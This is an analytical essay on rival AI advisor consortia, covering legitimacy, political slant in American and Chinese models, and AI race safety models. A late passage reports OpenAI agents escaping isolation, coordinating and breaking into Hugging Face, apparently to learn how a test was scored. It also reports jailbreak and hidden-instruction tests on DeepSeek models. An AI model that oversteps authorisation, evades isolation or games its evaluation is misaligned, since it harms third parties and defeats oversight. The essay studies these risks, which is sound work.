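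States seem likely to use rival advisors in the same way, since a ministry can ask two systems the same question as easily as Chile could order two vaccines. But this depends on the suppliers allowing it. Under Intelsat's permanent treaty, the Assembly could only make recommendations about a member's plans to use a separate satellite system. A Western consortium that worried about leaks could forbid its members from joining a rival, and then the satellite case would be a poor guide.

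An advisor's owner might also lack some of the first group's reasons to let others in. Each country that joined Intelsat made the network more useful to the rest. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States also needed other states to build or allow ground stations, and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each country had one vote. An advisor would work without any users in Zambia, so its owner would have weaker reasons to offer good terms.

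The biggest difference from these cases is that a superhuman advisor might help build its successor, which satellites and vaccines could not do. If it sped up its holder's research, the gap could widen while everyone else negotiated. An American satellite that relayed telephone calls did not speed up the design of the next one, so using it did not put Soviet engineers further behind. A country that got Pfizer's vaccine a year late had lost lives in the meantime, but its doses then worked as well as anyone else's.

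If the leader's advantage kept growing, delay would weaken an excluded state's bargaining position. Suppose a rival's system is worth 60% as much to the state as the leader's today, and that share falls by a third each year. After three years the rival's system would be worth about 18% as much, and a threat to rely on it would no longer be persuasive. In 1964 the Europeans accepted poor terms partly because they expected the American lead to shrink before the next round of talks. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expected its lead in AI to grow. A promise to renegotiate would also be worth less to the other states, which could have little left to bargain with by then.

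Reactors are the closest of the five to an advisor in this respect, because using one gave a country trained people, and sometimes material, that it could use for something more dangerous. An advisor could teach its users much more, including how to build a better AI. That makes access more valuable to a developing country, but it also gives suppliers a reason to restrict access. After 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on restricting sales of plutonium plants despite the Cold War. If the United States and China came to think the same way about advisors, an excluded state might be unable to buy one from either.

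## What rival consortia would do to the advisor's legitimacy

If a rival advisor appears, governments will have to decide which advisor's answers to accept. A Western consortium that shut developing countries out would have a weak claim to advise the whole world. A rival would weaken that claim further, because the consortium could no longer say that its advisor was the only one available. But its standing with its own members might improve, because they would have stayed when they could have joined the rival.

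### The right to rule and belief in that right

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A consortium might deserve support that the Kenyan public refuses, or win undeserved support through publicity. China's government could weaken public belief in a Western advisor's legitimacy just by campaigning against the advisor. To change whether the advisor has the right to rule, it would have to change the facts, for example by offering something better.

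Buchanan and Keohane define ruling as making rules and penalizing people for breaking them or rewarding people for keeping them. An advisor does neither, but the consortium that runs it decides who may use it and which questions it will answer. The advisor's answers may also have their own authority. Buchanan and Keohane say that people have a "content-independent" reason to follow a rule if they should follow it whatever they think of its content, as when they have agreed to a club's rules. A finance minister who can't follow the advisor's reasoning, and accepts an answer because of where it came from, is in much the same position.

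The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from open and fair procedures. In her view, good procedures can't make up for poor participation or poor results, but bad procedures can discredit both. A closed Western advisor that discovered a cheap malaria drug would have some output legitimacy in Malawi but no input legitimacy. Anyone who thinks all affected people should have a say would object to Malawi's exclusion however good the drug was.

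### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. They set their standard lower than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and could never agree to support an institution if it had to be fully just. It has five parts:

- Democratic states that respect rights should continue to consent to the institution.
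- The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights (minimal moral acceptability).
- No feasible alternative should provide significantly greater benefits (comparative benefit).
- Its conduct should broadly match its own procedures and stated goals (institutional integrity).
- It should give outsiders the information to judge all this, and let them challenge its goals and the question of whom it answers to (epistemic virtues).

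Moral acceptability, benefit and integrity each strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy, and the more fully it satisfies them, the stronger the claim. An institution that falls short on any of them isn't automatically illegitimate.

A closed Western consortium would have the consent of its own democratic members but not of Brazil or South Africa. Their refusal would count heavily if the consortium set terms for their users, and much less if it left them alone. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that answers only to democratic governments may neglect the people who are worst off, because those governments answer to their own voters and tend to be richer than others. That problem would be severe in a consortium with no poor members.

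Exclusion by itself probably doesn't violate minimal moral acceptability. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The consortium's ability to help Malawi doesn't prove that it owes Malawi help. But members could violate the requirement by how they used the advisor, for instance to plan a blockade that starved civilians.

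A consortium's integrity depends on whether it does what it promises. A consortium that promises to benefit all humanity and then refuses most of it breaks its promise, while one that claims only to serve its members can exclude everyone else and still keep its word. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about the WTO, which would undermine its claim to legitimacy if it promised all members the benefits of freer trade but consistently denied them to weaker members. So if two consortia had the same closed policy, the one that promised less would be more legitimate.

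Exclusion does the most damage to accountability. Buchanan and Keohane say that holding an institution to account requires standards, information about whether it meets them, and the ability to penalize it if it doesn't. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A closed consortium could be just as accountable to the US and British governments, while an excluded state would have neither the information nor any way to penalize the consortium.

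### How a rival changes the test of benefit

While there is only one advisor, it easily passes the test of comparative benefit, because the alternative is to have none. Buchanan and Keohane also allow that an institution that fails one or two requirements might still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim enough and it is able and willing to correct the fault. A consortium with the only advisor could excuse its closed membership on these grounds for a while, but not once a decent rival opened.

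Suppose the Western advisor is worth 100 a year to each of its 40 members and nothing to 150 excluded states, while a rival offers all 190 a system worth 40. The members would benefit more from the Western advisor, and the excluded states from the rival. In total, the Western advisor provides 4,000 and the weaker rival 7,600. The verdict depends on whose benefits count, which Buchanan and Keohane don't specify for a case like this. If the Western consortium admitted everyone, and its advisor remained worth 100 to each state, it would provide 19,000 and do better than the rival whether we counted only the original members' benefits or everyone's.

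The rival counts as an alternative only if it is feasible, states can switch to it without excessive difficulty, and it meets the same minimal moral requirement. A Chinese advisor would barely affect the comparison if only five partners could use it, or if its operators used it to hunt down dissidents. The Western advisor's legitimacy would therefore depend partly on how its rival was run.

### Answers that users cannot check

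Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If the advisor proposes a new alloy, a laboratory can make and test it. But a ministry that asks about a mining royalty may never learn whether the answer was good, so it has to trust the people who trained the advisor and those who run it.

Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders in this position to the buyer of a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic look at it, and who reasonably suspects the car as a result. Inspecting an advisor would require training records, a list of the questions the system refuses, and the freedom to run tests. The operator might have an honest reason to withhold these, since they could help someone copy or misuse the system, but an excluded state couldn't tell that reason from an excuse. The operator's own tests don't fully solve this. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave its model Claude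 94% for political even-handedness on an evaluation that Anthropic designed.

A rival would give users a second opinion. Suppose two advisors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. On the other 18%, a user with no further information can do no better than pick an answer at random. The user's overall accuracy is still 90%, but now the user knows which questions need more work.

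The public might believe both systems less, even though users were better informed, because two supposedly superhuman systems would contradict each other on nearly one question in five. Their errors would probably not be independent, since developers train on much of the same text. If the two systems tended to make the same mistakes, an answer they agreed on would be less than 99% likely to be correct.

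### Two states and one river

Suppose an upstream state belongs to the Western consortium, and a downstream state that the consortium excluded uses the rival's advisor. The upstream state has built a dam with a 60-cubic-kilometre reservoir, and the two governments must agree on how fast to fill it.

The Western advisor predicts that the river will carry 55 cubic kilometres a year and recommends giving the downstream state 40. The remaining 15 a year would fill the reservoir in four years. The rival predicts a flow of 50 and recommends giving the downstream state 44, which leaves 6 a year and would fill the reservoir in ten years.

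The two answers differ on both facts and fairness. If the Western advisor adopted the rival's forecast, its answer would rise from four years to six. The states could work together on that two-year difference by pooling their flow records and testing each system's forecasts against years that weren't in its training data. The other four years of difference come from how much water the downstream state should get, which no measurement of the river can settle. The 1997 UN convention on shared rivers requires "equitable and reasonable" use and precautions against significant harm, but it gives no formula. An advisor might predict how a court would apply those words, but would have no authority to decide the case.

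A third advisor could help only if neither bloc had built it. The International Court of Justice could rule if both states accepted its jurisdiction, but it has struggled with rival experts. In a case decided in 2010, Argentina and Uruguay gave it conflicting studies of pollution from a pulp mill on their shared river. The court weighed the evidence itself, and two dissenting judges said it should have consulted its own experts. Such experts might not help much if they couldn't follow either advisor's reasoning.

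The 1997 convention also lets either party call for a fact-finding commission after six months of failed negotiation. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. This looks like the most practical option, because the commission could give both advisors the same data and separate disagreement over rainfall from disagreement over fairness. But the states only have to consider its findings in good faith. States may abandon even a binding procedure during a dispute. The 1960 treaty between India and Pakistan on the Indus provides for neutral experts and arbitration, but India announced in April 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.

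Even with only one advisor, and so no conflicting answer, the downstream state would have had good reason to reject a four-year plan. It couldn't have checked its neighbour's answer, which would have come from a system it wasn't allowed to use.

### Political slant in American and Chinese models

The nearest evidence on how AI judges disputes between states comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). Bladon and Bent gave seven families of small open-weight models, three Western and four Chinese, 79 short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied which country was the aggressor and based their main results on 31 accounts that produced consistent answers. They also compared each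 model before and after post-training, when a developer shapes it into an assistant.

Post-training made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models more favourable. Six of the seven shifts were in the expected direction, which could be luck (p = 0.125), though a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). After post-training, only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 clearly favoured China, at odds of about 18 to 1, and those odds fell to about 2 to 1 when it explained its reasoning before choosing.

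Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested a more ordinary task, writing about political issues. They gave two American and two Chinese models 36,000 requests each, in English and Chinese, on 60 issues, and had another model rate each text's stance. On issues about the United States, about 30% of the Chinese models' Chinese-language texts were mostly or wholly negative, compared with 8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 16% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

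The language of the request mattered slightly more overall than the country where the model was made. On issues about China, 6% of GPT-4o-mini's texts were wholly favourable in English, compared with 22% in Chinese. Two ministries could therefore get conflicting advice from the same advisor if they asked in different languages, even if no rival existed.

Censorship is a more obvious problem. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models and two of the other Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace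 Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the cause is regulation rather than weak technology. Pan and Xu caution that their design can't prove this. But Chinese developers answer to the state. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed mandatory registration with China's internet regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

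Chinese and American models can also be alike. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country two surveys of moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. Models from both countries answered more like Americans. On the survey where a model's origin made a detectable difference, the Chinese models leaned toward American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Chinese sources influence American models too. Fortune reported that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

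These findings are compatible, because a model can share Americans' views on divorce and still take China's side on Taiwan. So if the blocs' advisors gave a Kenyan ministry the same advice, their agreement might reflect assumptions that few Kenyans share. None of the models was close to a superhuman advisor, and developers may learn to remove such slants. But the studies show that outsiders can find slant in models they can use. An excluded state couldn't run any of these tests on a closed advisor. Even a state with ordinary use of the advisor couldn't repeat Bladon and Bent's comparison, which also requires the model as it was before post-training.

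The river commission could borrow part of their method by asking each advisor the same question with the two states' names swapped. An answer that changed with the names would be suspect. Invented names might not be neutral, since Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" over the English-sounding "Bretherland", and the French model Mistral did the opposite. It would also be hard to disguise a real river from a system that had data on its flow.

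### Whether staying counts as consent

Rivals arguably make an advisor more legitimate. If only one consortium has an advisor, its members must accept its terms or go without. Members that stay when they could move to a comparable rival have in some sense consented. Buchanan and Keohane's view of consent supports part of this. They think consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and call a weak democracy's participation in the WTO "hardly voluntary" because it would lose so much by staying out. If the leading advisor is worth 100 a year to a member and a rival is worth 90, the member would lose 10 by switching instead of 100 by going without, so its decision to stay is more voluntary. The threat of departures might also improve the terms, as Chinese lending probably did for the World Bank's borrowers.

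But if the rival is worth only 20, a member that leaves loses 80 a year, so staying is weak evidence that it accepts the rules. The philosopher David Hume made this objection to the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. It is similarly hard to call Greece's decision to stay in the euro in July 2015 approval of its creditors' terms. Its voters rejected the terms by 61% to 39%, and about a week later its government accepted another harsh programme, largely because the alternative might have been to leave the euro.

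A member might still find it hard to leave even if a rival were just as good. It could be halfway through a debt restructuring planned with its current advisor, or have trained its civil service to work with that system. It might also depend on the consortium's leading state for defence and fear that leaving would damage the alliance.

The argument doesn't apply to excluded states, because they can't leave a consortium that never admitted them. It also concerns the choices of governments, and when an unelected government keeps its country in a consortium, its citizens haven't consented.

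### WAICO by the same standard

WAICO has no advisor, but it would be the obvious organisation to host a rival one. It does better than a closed Western consortium on admission, since any state may apply, and China would have no veto in a full Council. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has most of the AI that members want. Members can also leave easily, but staying requires little of them, so a state's continued membership may reflect only indifference.

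The most serious criticism concerns human rights. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues that China's approach rests on "cyber sovereignty". By this he means a model of digital governance in which human rights law doesn't constrain states. In his view, WAICO can spread this model without replacing other institutions, by training officials and setting technical standards until China's practices look normal. Ludovika found no mention of human rights in the launch statements beyond a reference to safe use.

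Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this is a reason for suspicion but not yet a failure. They require an institution not to persist in violating basic rights, and WAICO can't have done that because it has barely started work. It also isn't responsible for all of its members' abuses. But membership can matter. Buchanan and Keohane recall that the UN's former Human Rights Commission lost its credibility because it included notorious abusers. The comparison is imperfect, since WAICO exists to spread AI rather than to protect rights, as the Commission did. Caster's case would become much stronger if WAICO's courses taught officials to censor or track critics, so the content of those courses is worth publishing.

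WAICO's early record on openness is mixed. Its founding agreement was not public two days after the signing, Ludovika reported, so outsiders couldn't check what 29 governments had agreed to. The text has since become available.

Countries may still trust WAICO more than its record justifies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, suggests that rapid changes in American policy, including the brief controls on Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner. A ministry that lost access to a model overnight in June 2026 might care more about that than about the missing language on human rights.

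SESEC reports an estimate that WAICO's members cover nearly half the world's population, but even if it were accurate, it wouldn't settle the question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that state consent is enough, because a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on. Even on a generous count, the members with competitive elections, including Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia, have roughly 700 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. A consortium of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia would cover about 1.1 billion people, nearly all of them in democracies, but they are only 13% of the world's population, and the consortium would have no mandate from the other 87%.

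## What rival consortia would do to safety

A second advisor could catch the first one's mistakes, but it could also push the first one's developer to hurry and neglect safety. Most formal models of technology races focus on the second effect. That danger comes from competition between developers, and American and Chinese developers are already competing. Developing countries that joined a Chinese consortium would probably add much less risk than the existing race does, and they would probably add more by hosting data centres than by contributing money.

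### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

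A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them.

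Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The team also wins one time in n anyway, and then runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(en).
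- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Stronger teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.
- **Everyone knows everything.** If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stops trying when these are equal, at s = Δ/e, so the leader takes that level of precaution and no more.

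In all three cases, safety can't go above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the first formula gives a safety level of 1/2 and a 50% chance of disaster for two teams, and a safety level of 1/5 and an 80% chance for five. The table adds the other two cases, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities, and a lower level of enmity.

| Enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
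|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows μ or e for a real race, so these figures are not forecasts. A lone team in this model has no reason to skimp on safety, so the risk is zero with no rivals. In the first column, adding one fully hostile rival raises it to 50%, and adding three more raises it by only another 30 percentage points. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case.

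Adding teams can even reduce the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

The race also hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities have an expected payoff of 1/6 each. If both took every precaution, that would rise to 1/2 each, but either team could then gain by taking fewer precautions.

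### Luck, secrecy and a second accident

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and over 99% at m = 50.

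When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so it takes more care. As m falls towards zero, both states take every precaution.

The two models give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that, when enmity is high, a race is more dangerous if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found this only in very decisive races, where luck plays little part. In their main example, openness is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above that. States that can see each other's progress may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions to win. A near tie is less of a reason to take risks when luck plays a large part.

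Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of harmful secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model well, but it isn't a test of the model because they chose it as an illustration.

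Another of their changes lets either team cause a disaster, whereas in the original model only the winner can. This is especially relevant to rival consortia, because two advisors operating at the same time could each cause one. If both states' precautions count equally towards overall safety, and the other assumptions are those that gave a 50% risk for two teams, each state chooses a safety level of 1/4 and the risk rises to 75%. Precautions still slow a state down, but they protect it less because its rival's carelessness can also cause a disaster.

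Researchers also dispute whether a bigger danger would stop a race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk rules out perpetual racing, though hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms to hold back. A lot depends on how bad it is to come second. A government that considers second place as bad as a catastrophe won't slow down to prevent one. President Trump sounded close to this view in November 2026 when he said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*).

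*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such thinking is partly self-fulfilling, since a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. It also argues that governments may overestimate the benefits of winning. If so, the two main developers could still slow down. But while they keep racing, a developing country that picks a side changes the risk only through what it gives to or gets from that side.

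### Money and data-centre sites

Developing countries would rarely add a team of their own, but they could help the second developer catch up by becoming its customers or hosting its data centres.

The new members' money would probably make little difference. If the Chinese developer spends $50 billion a year and doubles its spending every year, a contribution of $3 billion a year would add 6%. The developer would then reach any given level of spending about a month sooner.

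Data centres could matter more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If that forecast is right and computing power doubles every year, losing that share would set China back about seven months. The American chip rule of November 2026 is meant to close off this source. A country could keep some of it open by ignoring evasion or by hosting Chinese-made chips that the rule doesn't cover, but it could do that under an ordinary lease, without joining a consortium.

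Researchers disagree about whether a stronger second developer makes the race more dangerous. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it does when both sides can see the gap between them. At full enmity, if the leader's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, the leader lowers its safety by 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by contrast, found that players who were behind in a simulated AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe over safe development. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Helping the side that is behind might therefore make it more careful, although players in an experiment risk much less than governments do.

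Enmity may explain part of the disagreement. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that has limited ability or is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work differently, saying that a larger gap between leader and laggard raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If the American and Chinese governments are very hostile to each other, revenue from developing countries might reduce the danger a little by narrowing the gap.

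A stronger laggard might also find it easier to make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. So extra support for China's developers could make such a pact possible or ruin it, depending on how far behind they were when they got it.

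### Looser conditions as a way to win members

Two consortia that compete for members may also compete on their rules. If the Western consortium set a strict threshold for withholding harmful answers, its rival could attract members by setting a looser one and answering more questions. Some of the extra answers would be useful and harmless, but others would help a member's government design a weapon.

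The Western consortium might then loosen its own rule to keep its members. Either consortium could do this without believing the looser rule was safe, if it expected to lose important members otherwise. The pressure would be weak if only small states that contributed little might leave, and stronger if Indonesia or Brazil threatened to.

WAICO would not stop this, because it has no known binding safety duty for its members. But some members would want stricter rules. A health ministry that used the advisor to set drug doses would lose more from a bad answer than it saved on audits, and a poor country would have the least money to clean up after an accident. Competition could also improve some rules. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 blocked harmless requests more often after June 2026, and a rival with a more accurate filter could win customers without adding any risk.

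So the danger depends on whom a loose rule harms. A member government has a reason to choose carefully if a bad answer to its question would harm only its own country, but much less reason if the answer would help it to harm its neighbours.

### Open weights that nobody can recall

China could also win members by releasing the weights of a system close to its best. Nobody could recall the copies if a serious flaw appeared later, and more people would be able to make a dangerous decision alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines what happens. Suppose each group that holds a model has a 10% chance of wrongly judging some dangerous use to be safe. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 19% if two decide independently and 88% if twenty do.

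Excluding developing countries from the Western advisor probably wouldn't lead to more open releases. Chinese companies were releasing weights to everyone long before WAICO existed. If China formed a consortium around an advisor, it could offer members exclusive use, which would give it a reason to keep the weights closed. An open release seems more likely if China wants goodwill from many countries and doesn't expect them to pay.

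### Test results that stay inside a bloc

Rival developers might build advisors in similar ways and end up with the same flaw. Suppose each bloc's testers have a 60% chance of finding the flaw before release, and their tests are independent. If the blocs share results, the chance that they find it rises to 84% (1 − 0.4²). Otherwise, each bloc has a 40% chance of releasing a flawed advisor, even if the other has found the flaw.

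*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy. Developers have good reasons not to share everything, since a detailed account of a failure may reveal to a rival how capable the system is, or show an attacker how to cause the failure again. But they could still disclose that a flaw exists and how to repair it without explaining how to exploit it.

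Developing countries would normally depend on their own bloc for such warnings. A state with ties to both blocs, such as Kenya, could carry information between them, but only if it had specialists who could understand the reports and each side allowed it to pass them on. A bloc that insisted its members leave the other would lose this route too.

### Tests of Chinese models

Several tests suggest that Chinese developers have put less effort into safeguards. In January 2025 Cisco, an American networking company, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 harmful requests from a standard set, using an automated method to get around its refusals. R1 complied with all 50. The problem was not limited to Chinese models, since Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the requests, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%.

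In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a larger evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common technique to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read for an ordinary task. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American frontier models.

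The center belongs to a government competing with China, and Cisco sells AI security products, so both had a reason to publicize bad results. But the differences are large, and other researchers could repeat the tests because DeepSeek released the weights.

Some of the difference comes from comparing open models with closed ones. In November 2025 Cisco tested eight open-weight models in conversations where the tester kept trying after a refusal. The attacks succeeded about 93% of the time against a model from the French company Mistral, 86% against Alibaba's Qwen3, and 26% against a small Google model. The French model did worst, so a developer's country alone is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks.

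The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, and failed both Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. By December those two had risen to a D, the same grade as Meta and xAI. The grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a company that does careful work in private can score badly.

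The 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic measured Chinese models' cyber capabilities, not how well they refused harmful requests. Weak safeguards matter more as models get closer to the frontier. None of these results shows how carefully a Chinese developer would treat a superhuman advisor, which would be far more dangerous than R1, to China as well as to everyone else.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

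The American record has a different problem. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to understand how the test was scored.

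The victim therefore knew about the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible. A developing country might have found it harder to identify its attacker. The incident also contradicts US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. Frudd reports that Bessent made the claim in November, four months after the intrusion.

The two records are hard to compare because DeepSeek's models did what a malicious person asked, while OpenAI's agents did something their developer had not authorised. A superhuman advisor that only answers questions would avoid some of the problem of unauthorised actions, but its developer might still test the same model as an agent.

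OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, which shows that a leading developer can slow down even during a race. If its closest rival was four months behind, the pause used up about 12% of OpenAI's lead. A pause long enough to fix a deeper problem would be much harder to justify to investors or a government.

### Whether two advisors would check each other

The best argument that a rival would improve safety is that each side could test the other's work. If there were only one advisor, its developer might miss or hide a flaw, and outsiders would have no comparable system to help them find it.

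A second opinion is less useful when both advisors make the same mistakes. Suppose each advisor gives a dangerous answer to 5% of hard questions. If their errors are independent, both fail on only 0.25% of questions, so the second advisor catches 95% of the first one's errors. But if three in five errors have a shared cause, both fail on just over 3%, and the second catches only about 39%. These figures assume that people can work out which answer is right when the advisors disagree.

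Current models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, two superhuman advisors would be worse at checking each other than two of today's models are.

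Shared training data is one likely cause of errors common to both systems, and a Chinese developer that trains its model on an American model's answers may also copy that model's errors. Excluding China from the Western advisor would make this copying harder, which might make the two systems more independent. Supporters of exclusion rarely mention this benefit.

The check should work better for political slant, since Bladon and Bent found that post-training usually moved Western and Chinese models in opposite directions. Two advisors would therefore probably reveal each other's bias about a border, but might both miss the same error about a virus. Both could also tend to give answers that please their graders, since developers in both countries use similar training methods.

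A developer would also have to let its rival's experts test the advisor more deeply than an ordinary account allows. The blocs could hold these tests at a neutral site without exchanging weights, though each would worry that the other's experts had come to copy its system.

Another argument for a rival is that it would prevent a single holder from dominating everyone else. If only one government had the advisor, other states might be unable to match its military planning or detect its covert operations. A second advisor could help them do both. People who fear domination more than accidents could reasonably accept some extra accident risk to prevent it.

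This protection would be weak if the rival were far behind, and it would not cover every country. China's advisor might deter the United States from threatening China but do nothing for Zambia unless China chose to help. Two dominant powers could also agree to leave each other alone while each pressured smaller states nearby.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss some of these risks. Officials held a first round of AI talks during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led that round, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

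During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. That would help testers in both countries, but a country can explain how it tests models without revealing what it found.

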